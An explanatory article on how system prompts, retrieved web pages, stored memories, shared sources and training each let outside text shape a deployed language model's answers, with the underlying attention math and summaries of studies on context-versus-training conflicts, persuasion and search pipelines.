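# How retrieved web content and user conversations can affect a deployed language model's outputs without retraining

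## What the model is, what surrounds it, and five ways text can reach an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use this to answer questions. A company builds the model over months and then deploys it, which means making it available to users. After that, the model normally stays the same until a successor replaces it, but its answers can still change within hours. Someone who asks the same question in the morning and in the evening may get different answers because a new web page went up at noon, or because of a remark in an earlier chat. In both cases, text from outside the model has reached the answer. Text can do this in several ways, which people often confuse, and who else will see the change and how long it will last depend on which way the text took.

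### Weights and training

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software developer Simon Willison estimates in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024) that a token is about three quarters of a word. How the model processes tokens depends on its weights, a set of numbers that fills many gigabytes.

Training sets the weights. In Willison's simplified account, the developer first runs terabytes of text through the model, so that its weights capture how words relate to each other and it can finish sentences. Further training with example answers and human ratings then makes it useful in conversation. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this later stage changes the same weights rather than adding a removable filter. So "training" covers any process that changes the weights.

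Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Inference uses the model's weights without changing them. Willison quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the model as a static file, which never changes.

### The context and the software that fills it

Anything the weights do not supply must come from the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context window is the limit on the context's size. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the training data, and gives a limit of one million tokens for the current Claude models. Anthropic's lesson for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

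The user writes only part of this text. An application around the model assembles its context. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components: standing instructions, knowledge from outside sources, descriptions of the tools the model can use, notes from earlier interactions, information about the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The company that runs the application writes the standing instructions, called the system prompt. A search tool can add web pages, and a memory store outside the model can add notes from past chats. In an example Anthropic gives for Claude Code, its programming tool, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, notes from earlier sessions take 680 and facts about the user's computer take 280, all before the user types anything.

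A few lines of context can give a model information about events that its training data does not cover. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. The training data of another of its models, Claude Opus 5, stopped before these events, so the company described them in a notice in that model's system prompt, which Willison (2026) quoted in August. In Anthropic's published wording, Claude "knows about them only from this notice". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and apps use these prompts, but updates to them do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. So a developer who calls Claude Opus 5 directly, with no search tool and no notice, should get no reliable account of the suspension, even though the weights are the same.

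### An answer as a sample

A compact notation covers all of this. An answer is a sample from

p(y | c; θ)

Here y is the answer, c is the context and θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for all the weights. The letter p is a probability distribution: it assigns every possible answer a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The model does not produce y in one go. It works token by token, and each new token depends on the context and on the tokens already written:

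p(y | c; θ) = p(y₁ | c; θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, c; θ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, c; θ) × …

Mei and colleagues use the same formula with slightly different symbols.

Sampling means that at each step the software picks one token from the distribution, usually with some randomness, so the same c and θ can produce different answers. Lin treats the difference between a distribution and a single sample from it as one of four distinctions people need to reason about these systems. For example, a model with no recent news, asked about the Alder Bridge in an invented town, might answer "open" nine times in ten and "closed" once in ten. Adding a notice of closure to c might raise the share of "closed" to 97 percent. One reply of "closed" proves little, since it could have come from either distribution, but twenty replies would settle which distribution the model was sampling from.

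The formula also assumes that the computers serving the model deliver the right c and do the arithmetic correctly, which is usually true.

### Why a chat seems continuous

The model p(y | c; θ) is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one answer to the next. Producing y does not change θ, and c is lost unless another program has saved it.

A chat feels continuous because the application sends the whole conversation again at every turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who build on the models behind ChatGPT, calls each request "independent and stateless". Its example is a knock-knock joke in which the application has to send the opening "knock knock" and the model's "Who's there?" along with "Orange" for the model to respond properly. The token counts in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* show the same thing. A greeting to Claude uses 12 input tokens, and the next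 request, which contains the greeting, Claude's reply and a new question, uses 30. The guide adds that developers can write the earlier replies themselves instead of using Claude's. The model keeps no record of its own to check them against.

Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that a developer sends only the new message. The stored record remains separate from the model's weights. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time, and a stored thread in the test version of Anthropic's service expires five minutes after its last request. For long conversations, Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to select which parts of the history to send, since they cannot always send all of it. Some applications drop the oldest turns, and others replace the original text with a summary written by the model. A remark from two hours ago may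 therefore be in c word for word, in a shortened form, or not at all.

Willison wrote his 2024 essay because so many people pictured this differently. He had heard from users who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot, and he told them they were wasting their time. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found the same belief in interviews with 18 users. One participant asked whether memory meant taking old chats, relabelling them and training the model on them. Others believed that nothing survives outside a single chat window. With only 18 participants, most of them in their early twenties, the study cannot show how common either belief is. Lin treats the two beliefs as halves of one misconception and recommends asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it.

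Willison's statement that every new chat starts with no text from earlier ones is out of date. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list memory as on by default in Claude's personal plans. He is still right that chatting does not train the model, because these products work by putting old text back into c. He also warned that a company may keep chats and train a later model on some of them.

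### The five routes

Text can reach an answer by five routes:

- **Typed.** Someone writes the text straight into the current request. Usually this is the user, with messages and attached files, but the company's system prompt belongs here too.
- **Retrieved.** The application fetches the text from outside, for instance from a web page, while it is preparing the answer.
- **Remembered.** The application saved the text, or a note about it, during an earlier conversation with the same user and now puts it back.
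- **Shared between users.** The text comes from somebody else and arrives through something that people have in common: a public page, a joint memory store, or the machinery that serves everyone's requests.
- **Trained on.** A company includes the text in training, and the weights change.

Typed, retrieved and remembered text all end up in c, while training changes θ. The shared route can involve either, because it is defined by whose text it is. If one user writes a forum post and another user's assistant finds it, the text is both retrieved and shared. An investigator can use the first label to work out where to look for the text, and the second to identify that one person's words have affected another person's answer.

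Removing the text from c while leaving θ unchanged tests whether its effect comes through the context or the weights. The test compares p(y | c; θ) with p(y | c′; θ), where c′ is the context without the text. If the effect disappears, the text was working through the context; if it persists, the weights are the likely source.

They are only the likely source, because it is easy to leave a copy behind. If a user deletes the message about the bridge but keeps the model's reply, which repeats the news, the reply goes back into c at the next turn and the effect survives. A summary of the conversation can preserve the text in the same way. So can stored notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. The condition on θ can also fail, since a company may switch to a newer model between the two trials. And if other people's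 requests disturb the serving computers without any of their text entering c, an investigator would have to remove those requests to detect the effect, because removing text from c would not reveal it.

### One bridge closure, five routes

Suppose the town council closes Alder Bridge on December 1, 2026, and reopens it on March 1, 2027. No current Claude model has the closure in its weights, because Anthropic's table of models lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

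Ana, who lives in the town, tells the assistant that the bridge is closed and asks for a way to the hospital. The next reply can take the closure into account, but other users' answers don't change. The effect lasts as long as her message, or a summary of it, stays in the conversation, and it doesn't carry over to a new chat if memory is off. If the company behind the assistant had put the closure in its system prompt, the information would have been available immediately in every user's conversations in that application, until the company edited the prompt.

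The council also posts a notice on its website. The notice can now affect anyone's answer, provided that their assistant runs a search and the search returns that page. This can begin as soon as the search engine has found the notice, which may take minutes or days. The effect ends when the council takes the page down or other pages displace it in the results, although a conversation that has already fetched the notice may still contain the old text. Two neighbours who ask on the same evening can get opposite answers if only one of their assistants searches.

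Ana's assistant may also have saved a note that she avoids Alder Bridge because it is closed. The note affects only Ana, usually from her next conversation onwards. It lasts until she deletes it or the application revises it, so the assistant may still be sending her the long way round in April, a month after the bridge reopens.

Ben, another resident, mistakenly believes that the council will never reopen the bridge. If he says so only in a private chat, it should not affect the answers Ana gets. If he posts it on a public forum, her assistant may retrieve the post and repeat his mistake. The same can happen if they share an office assistant that keeps one memory for the whole team. In both of these cases, Ben's text can affect anyone whose assistant draws on the shared source, from when the text becomes available there until someone removes it. In principle, a fault in the serving system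 could also put part of Ben's chat into Ana's. This would probably be brief and hard for either of them to trace.

Training is the slowest route and has the widest reach. If a company trains its next model on the council's notice, the notice could affect everyone who uses that model, with or without search, but only after the model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and June 9 as its release date, more than four months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 and September 1 for its successor, at least two months apart. With similar delays, a model whose data ended in December 2026 would come out between March and May 2027, after the bridge had reopened. It might then stay in service for a year or more, since Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. One local notice may well leave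 no usable trace, because the weights hold what Lin calls a "lossy" compression of the training data. If it did leave one, the model could still describe the bridge as closed well into 2028 whenever nothing in c corrected it.

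## How text in the context changes an answer while the weights stay fixed

The same model, with the same weights, can say Alder Bridge is open when the council's closure notice is missing from its context and closed when the notice is included. Researchers call this kind of change in-context learning.

### From earlier tokens to the next one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention. Suppose the context contains the notice "The council closed Alder Bridge" and a question about it, and the model has so far replied "The bridge is". To get the next token, the software does the following:

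1. It turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them.
2. It multiplies each vector by three fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of "is" encodes what information would be useful at this point, the key of an earlier token encodes what kind of information that token offers, and the value is the information itself.
3. It compares the query of "is" with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. If "closed" scored 3 and four other tokens scored 1 each, "closed" would get 65 percent.
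4. It mixes the values in proportion to these shares and adds the result to the vector for "is", which now carries information from the notice.
5. It passes the new vector through a feed-forward network, which is a further set of fixed weights. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat through dozens of layers, each with its own weights.
6. After the last layer, another fixed matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the software converts these scores into probabilities.

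The conversion in steps 3 and 6 is the softmax function. It gives item i the share e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), where sᵢ is its score and the sum runs over all the items.

If "open" and "closed" are the only possible next words, the model gives "open" a 90 percent chance when its score is 2.2 higher than that of "closed" (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9). It gives "closed" a 97 percent chance when the score for "closed" is 3.5 higher. A notice that takes the model from the first case to the second shifts the gap between the scores by 5.7 without changing any weight matrix.

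In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about capital cities and applied the final scoring step to the vectors after each layer to find where the outcome becomes visible. The scores for the answer learned in training and the answer in the context separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

### Context as a temporary weight update

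Some researchers describe in-context learning as if it briefly retrained the model. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that simplified transformers trained on toy regression problems can process examples in the context in a way that matches gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce an error. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result that doesn't require a special form of attention or prompt.

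Take one attention layer and the feed-forward network after it. The network's first step multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W. Write a(c) for the vector that attention passes on for the current token when the whole context c is present, and a(c′) for the same vector when some text, such as the council's notice, is missing. Then removing the notice and adding the following matrix to W gives exactly the output that the notice would have given:

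ΔW = [W (a(c) − a(c′))] a(c′)ᵀ / ‖a(c′)‖²

Here a(c) and a(c′) are columns of numbers, ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ‖a(c′)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a(c′). The difference a(c) − a(c′) is what the notice contributed. The proof takes one line, because a(c′)ᵀa(c′) equals ‖a(c′)‖² and cancels:

(W + ΔW) a(c′) = W a(c′) + W (a(c) − a(c′)) = W a(c)

The rest of the network receives the same input either way, so it produces the same output. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. It changes W's output for vectors along a(c′) but not for vectors perpendicular to it. Many matrices would also produce this output, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

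The theorem assumes that the vector goes straight into a fully connected layer and that a(c′) is not zero. It covers one block without skip connections, which real transformers use to add a layer's input to its output. An appendix extends the result to stacks of blocks with skip connections, where the update also includes a vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the extended formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They did not test a language model, but the result is algebra, so it should carry over wherever the assumptions hold.

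The equivalence holds for any weights, including a network's random weights before training, and for older recurrent networks, which are poor at in-context learning. It therefore cannot by itself explain why transformers learn well from context. The gradient-descent interpretation also needs care because, as the paper points out, any sequence of changes to a matrix can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error. The paper recovers an ordinary regression error exactly only for simplified attention with hand-picked weights, although in its experiments with a trained transformer, the implicit updates resembled real fine-tuning.

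The equivalent update also differs from training, which would leave a changed W in place for every user. The computer never calculates or stores ΔW. Because ΔW depends on the token being processed, the notice corresponds to a different ΔW at each step of the answer, and in general no single fixed change to the weights reproduces the notice's effect exactly. (Averaging over many queries did give an approximation on a small regression model.) If the notice leaves the context, a(c) and a(c′) become equal and ΔW is zero. Another user's request, processed at the same moment on the same machine, goes through the original W.

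### When the context contradicts training

The model tends to follow a notice about a bridge it doesn't know, because training gave it no firm answer. Its answer is harder to predict when the context contradicts something it learned in training.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about who made a film or book, and placed one sentence with a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, at least for GPT-5.5, which answered 62 percent of the questions correctly without the added sentence. In a variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its own answer, it still followed the false sentence about 98 percent of the time, whether its answer had been right or wrong.

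The models followed the contradicting sentence less often when the conversation already contained their own answer as an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 followed it in 84 percent of cases overall, with 95 percent for the most obscure third of the subjects and 71 percent for the best known. DeepSeek V3's rate fell to 53 percent. The model's earlier answer is also part of the context, so this test does not strictly compare the influence of the weights with that of the context.

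Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6 percent of the time and Claude 8 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51 percent of the time and DeepSeek 71 percent.

The low figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude may make them look more resistant to false text than they are. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also tested models told to rely on their own knowledge, but it showed them whole passages, on questions for which published sources support more than one answer. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was far-fetched. So an instruction to ignore a document may work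 well against a single false sentence but much less well against a believable page. Given the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed with it.

Results were less consistent across the 31 open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Their standard prompt stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked what the capital of Poland is. Larger models gave the answer learned in training more often. Most models also did so more often for countries that people write about a lot, though this second pattern vanished in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. In some cases, models seemed to follow the false statement but simply didn't know the right answer, since the smaller ones could not say who wrote the books in the test even without a false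 statement.

Small changes to the prompt could have a larger effect than all of this. Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the context. Rewording the question while keeping the false statement the same changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on its learned answer by as much as 95 percentage points, according to the paper's results (its abstract gives a maximum of 80). In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. The same filler lowered that share in several newer models. A percentage for how often a model follows the context therefore applies to a specific model and prompt, and may change if either does.

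According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote on earlier experiments, context overrode what models had learned more readily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. This is a problem for news in particular, because users most need the context to update the facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but nearly all of his questions concerned facts that stay fixed.

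### Adding up evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given evidence, gives a standard to compare models with. In its odds form, the odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

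Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that Alder Bridge is closed, a probability of 10 percent. Ana then says that it is closed. If people are six times likelier to say so when it is true, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40 percent. Next the model reads the council's notice, which is 48 times likelier to exist if the bridge is closed:

1/9 × 6 × 48 = 32, a probability of 97 percent

With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition: −2.20 + 1.79 + 3.87 = 3.47. The sum assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If Ana learned of the closure only from the notice, her remark should add almost nothing to the sum.

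Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, fitted a formula of this kind to real models. They filled the context with up to 128 questions and answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to the next question. Leaving out a term for direct tampering with the model's internal activations, their formula is

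log odds = b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any of them, γ is the strength of a single example, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. In ordinary Bayesian updating on independent examples, α would be 0 and every example would add the same amount. In the paper, α had to be positive, so each further example counts for less than the one before.

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona's answer is 12 percent after 16 examples, 50 percent after 36 and 88 percent after 64. Without the discount, it would reach 50 percent after 6 examples and 88 percent after 8. In both cases the probability barely changes at first and then rises quickly, so a test with only a handful of examples can miss an effect that a longer context would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's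 behaviour at 0.98. This fit is impressive, but it is a fit to averages over many prompts, mostly on yes-or-no questions. Two other models of similar size were also tested, and all three are far smaller than today's leading systems.

Larger models may come closer to the Bayesian ideal. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured prior odds, likelihood ratios and final odds in separate conversations, using five families of models that had only been pretrained. The final odds were more consistent with the other two measurements in the larger and more capable models.

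One way models depart from Bayesian updating is in their response to wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood and expressed it in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it affirmed the false claim and also denied the true one, and they excluded facts the model had not already known. Across the 16 models analyzed, appeals to authority worked better than average, while hedged claims and reports of what somebody else believes worked worse. Bayesian reasoning could justify those differences, because an encyclopedia is better evidence than one person's belief. It is harder to justify the success of commands to remember the falsehood, emotional appeals, and the tone an adult uses with a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital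 of France is London").

Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally harder to persuade, with exceptions such as Qwen3-8B. All the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and every claim was false and came from a template. The ranking might differ with real users, who are often right.

Models also have trouble separating a user's belief from the truth of that belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a test in which ten open models only had to confirm what a user had just claimed to believe. When the user wrote "I vaguely remember", the models scored 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones. When the user wrote "I seriously doubt", they scored 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones. In many responses, the models checked whether the claim was true, which they had not been asked to do.

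Repeating a statement in the context can change a model's answer, though the effect varies. In Bayesian terms, the extra copies should have no effect because they add no information. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) compared answers with no repetition and with a thousand repetitions, and found that some changed after a few repetitions, some only after many, and some never. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) placed repeated statements in a simulated news feed before asking models to rate them, and found four different patterns of response among the models tested.

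### Debates, persuasion and long reading

Most of these experiments use a sentence or two of context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied what happens after a long conversation or text. They use "stated belief" to mean the answer a model gives to a question about its position, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

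The experiment had three stages. The model first answered a question, then worked through a task that filled its context, and then answered the same question again. The researchers used four tasks:

- **Debate.** Two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds.
- **Persuasion.** One model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind by a set technique: information, values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected people.
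- **Reading.** The model read and summarised a political text of up to 80,000 words. There were 14 texts, half conservative and half progressive.
- **Research.** The model looked up the same works on the web, using an agent that searches, summarises and writes a report.

The debates and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse. After reading or research, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and rent control. The researchers also measured behaviour with tasks such as approving or denying an applicant at a border checkpoint, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the action favoured.

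In the table, the first number is the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, and the second is the percentage of behaviours that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the information technique.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
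| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5's 1.7 percent after research is less than one of the 51 answers. Geng and colleagues attribute the small effect of research to the agent's keeping short excerpts and summaries, whereas the reading task supplied the text at length. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs moved within the first few rounds, and behaviour kept changing for longer. All of these changes depended on text in the context, although some retellings have described them as training.

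Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a model samples its answers and can switch sides when asked the same question twice. If it gives its preferred answer with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent for p = 0.9 and 6 percent for p = 0.97. The paper reports no control in which the researchers simply repeated the question or had the model read something irrelevant first. Its significance tests for reading and research compare the share of changed answers with zero. Since that share can't be negative, sampling noise alone could produce a significant result.

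This problem is worse for the debates because the researchers picked questions on which two models disagreed. If both models would answer "yes" nine times in ten, they will still sometimes disagree by chance. When they do, one of them has answered "no" and would probably answer "yes" if asked again.

Even so, noise can't explain all of the changes. GPT-5 went through debate and persuasion on the same kinds of questions, and it changed its answers 18 percentage points more often under persuasion. The research task is a rough control for the survey questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers in that task, so chance should not produce many more changes after reading. The reading figure is uncertain, since the paper's results for the 14 texts average 10.4 percent rather than 13.5, but both numbers are well above 1.7.

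The clearest evidence comes from a version in which the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100. With *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, in its context, Grok 4's ratings moved an average of 56 points away from its original positions. With each of the seven progressive texts, they moved an average of about one point or less. Most models already leaned progressive, so there was less room for those texts to shift their ratings, but random variation would not favour one political side so strongly. The same progressive texts still changed between 14 and 28 percent of Grok 4's either-or answers, which suggests a good part of the 27.2 percent in the table is noise or movement in both directions.

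The researchers also tried to find out which part of a text was responsible. Three conservative texts changed 90 percent of Grok 4's answers on ten selected topics, and still did so after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic. They concluded that the general framing caused the changes. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77 percent of answers, so for this model a few sentences on the topic seem to have been nearly enough to produce the same effect.

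Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, ran a related experiment on newer models, with controls that Geng and colleagues lacked but without anyone arguing with the model. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Temkit repeated every condition ten times. In fresh conversations, an average of 96 percent of the repeated answers to an item agreed with the majority, so two answers to the same item would differ up to about 8 percent of the time by chance.

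Compared with that baseline, a history of mostly one answer changed the probability of "no" by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items on which the model was uncertain from the start. Histories of mostly "no" had a larger effect than histories of mostly "yes", and 50 earlier judgments had no more effect than 5. Temkit recommends that anyone using a model as a judge start a fresh context for each item. This removes the effect completely because the earlier judgments were stored only in the context.

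## How a search-augmented assistant puts web pages into the context

The council's notice about Alder Bridge can change an answer only if its text gets into the model's context. The notice first goes through search, ranking and often trimming, and at any of these stages it can be dropped or lose the relevant sentence.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, shows one complete request, in which the model Claude looks up the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory.

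### The decision to search

An application offers the model a search tool by describing it in the context. The model then either answers directly or writes a search request. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about people or organisations that may have changed, or when the user explicitly asks it to. It answers directly when a question concerns established facts or text already in the conversation. By these criteria, Shannon's birth date needs no search unless the user asked for one, which we can't tell because the example omits the user's question.

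If the assistant doesn't search, no web pages enter its context. In January 2026, a few hours after the US captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* magazine asked several assistants about the event. ChatGPT replied that there had been no invasion and no capture. *Wired* attributed this to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

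Old training data can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT could search the web for newer information. But the comparison covers only one question on two dates. By the second date there was more news coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted the system in the meantime. The model's decision to search can also vary by chance, like the rest of its output. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails to search when it should.

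The model may not make this decision alone. A spokesperson for Perplexity, another AI search company, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computation on it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, companies use this automatic routing because live searches are slow and expensive, and don't disclose how the routing works.

Google makes a similar hidden decision about whether to show an AI Overview, a summary that appears above ordinary search results. This decision also depends heavily on how the user words the request. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an Overview for 64.7 percent of the searches phrased as questions and for 9.5 percent of the others.

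Developers have some control over whether the model searches. OpenAI lets them require a search, and Anthropic suggests using the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. Google leaves the Gemini model to determine whether a search would improve the answer.

### From question to query

The model next writes the search query, which in Anthropic's example is "claude shannon birth date". The search engine receives only this query, so it can't use any detail the model leaves out to find pages. If Ana asks how to get to the hospital tonight and the model searches for the hospital's address, the results may not include the notice about the bridge.

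Search queries can also include information the user did not type. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks about nearby restaurants. ChatGPT may estimate the user's location from their internet address and search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If a stored memory records that the user is vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" instead. A stored memory can therefore affect an answer by changing which pages the assistant finds, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

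An assistant often runs several queries to answer one question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", reads the results and then searches for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a term the researcher never used. A page from the first search can therefore influence the answer indirectly, by suggesting what to search for next.

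### The index and the ranking

A search engine looks up each query in an index, which it builds from copies of pages that its crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) collected earlier. If the council's web host blocks the crawler, the notice won't be in the index. OpenAI says a site has to admit a crawler called OAI-SearchBot to be eligible for ChatGPT's results. A publisher can also keep a page out of search engines by putting an instruction in it.

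Some assistants can fetch a page directly from its address, but they may still get an old version. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool keeps copies to save time and may not return the latest text, although Anthropic has since added a setting to bypass the stored copy. OpenAI has a setting that does the opposite and restricts the assistant to stored and indexed pages. An assistant could therefore open a council's page in the evening and get the morning's version, even if the council had corrected the page since then.

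Users often can't tell whose search index an assistant uses. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers". It names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that may receive queries from business and university accounts. Microsoft also uses Bing for the OpenAI models on its own cloud service. Anthropic's guide to its search tool does not name a search engine.

The companies disclose even less about ranking. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" and does not guarantee any site a place. Ordinary search results are a poor guide to what an assistant will use. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an average of 31.5 percent of the domains cited in an Overview were among the top five results for the same search, and 29.8 percent did not appear on the first page. The overlap in pages must be smaller still, since different pages can share a domain. Social media and video sites made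 up 14.2 percent of the Overviews' citations, compared with 49.9 percent of links on the first page. These figures cover only the pages that Google cited, and the model's context may have included others.

### Snippets and full pages

Once the search engine has chosen a page, the software can give the model either a short extract, called a snippet, or the full text. A snippet saves space but can omit a qualification. If the extract from the council's page ends after "Alder Bridge is closed from December 1", the model does not receive the reopening date in the next sentence.

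OpenAI says its reasoning models can search, open a page, and find text within a page. Developers can set the amount of search text to low, medium or high, but these settings don't correspond to an exact number of tokens. The context used for search is limited to 128,000 tokens, even if the model can take more. Anthropic provides separate tools for searching and fetching. Its basic search tool loads every result into the context, though in its guide Anthropic doesn't specify how much of each page a result contains. The fetch tool retrieves the full text of a page or PDF, but only from an address already in the conversation, such as one the user typed or a search returned.

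Anthropic estimates that the full text of an average web page takes up 2,500 tokens, a long page of technical documentation 25,000 and a research paper 125,000. Developers can cap how much text the web fetch tool returns, and the tool cuts off the rest. In one informal test, *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, navigation links filled a 5,000-token cap, so the tutorial on the page never reached the model. Another page came back with only a title, a notice and an empty menu because its content appeared only after a browser ran the page's JavaScript. The test relied on Claude's own account of what it had received, which is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that the tool does not support pages that load their content this way.

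### Letting code trim the results

Newer versions of Anthropic's tools can remove irrelevant text before the model reads it, a technique the company calls dynamic filtering. Claude writes a program that selects parts of the search results. The program runs outside the model, and only its output enters the context. For example, if a user asks Claude to compare two companies' share prices and earnings, Claude could write code that extracts those figures and discards the menus, advertisements and news around them.

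Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests on two sets of difficult searches. Each BrowseComp question has one answer, a fact chosen to be hard to find, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Each DeepsearchQA question has many answers, and the score combines how many of them the model found with how many of its answers were correct.

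| Test | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepsearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepsearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 |

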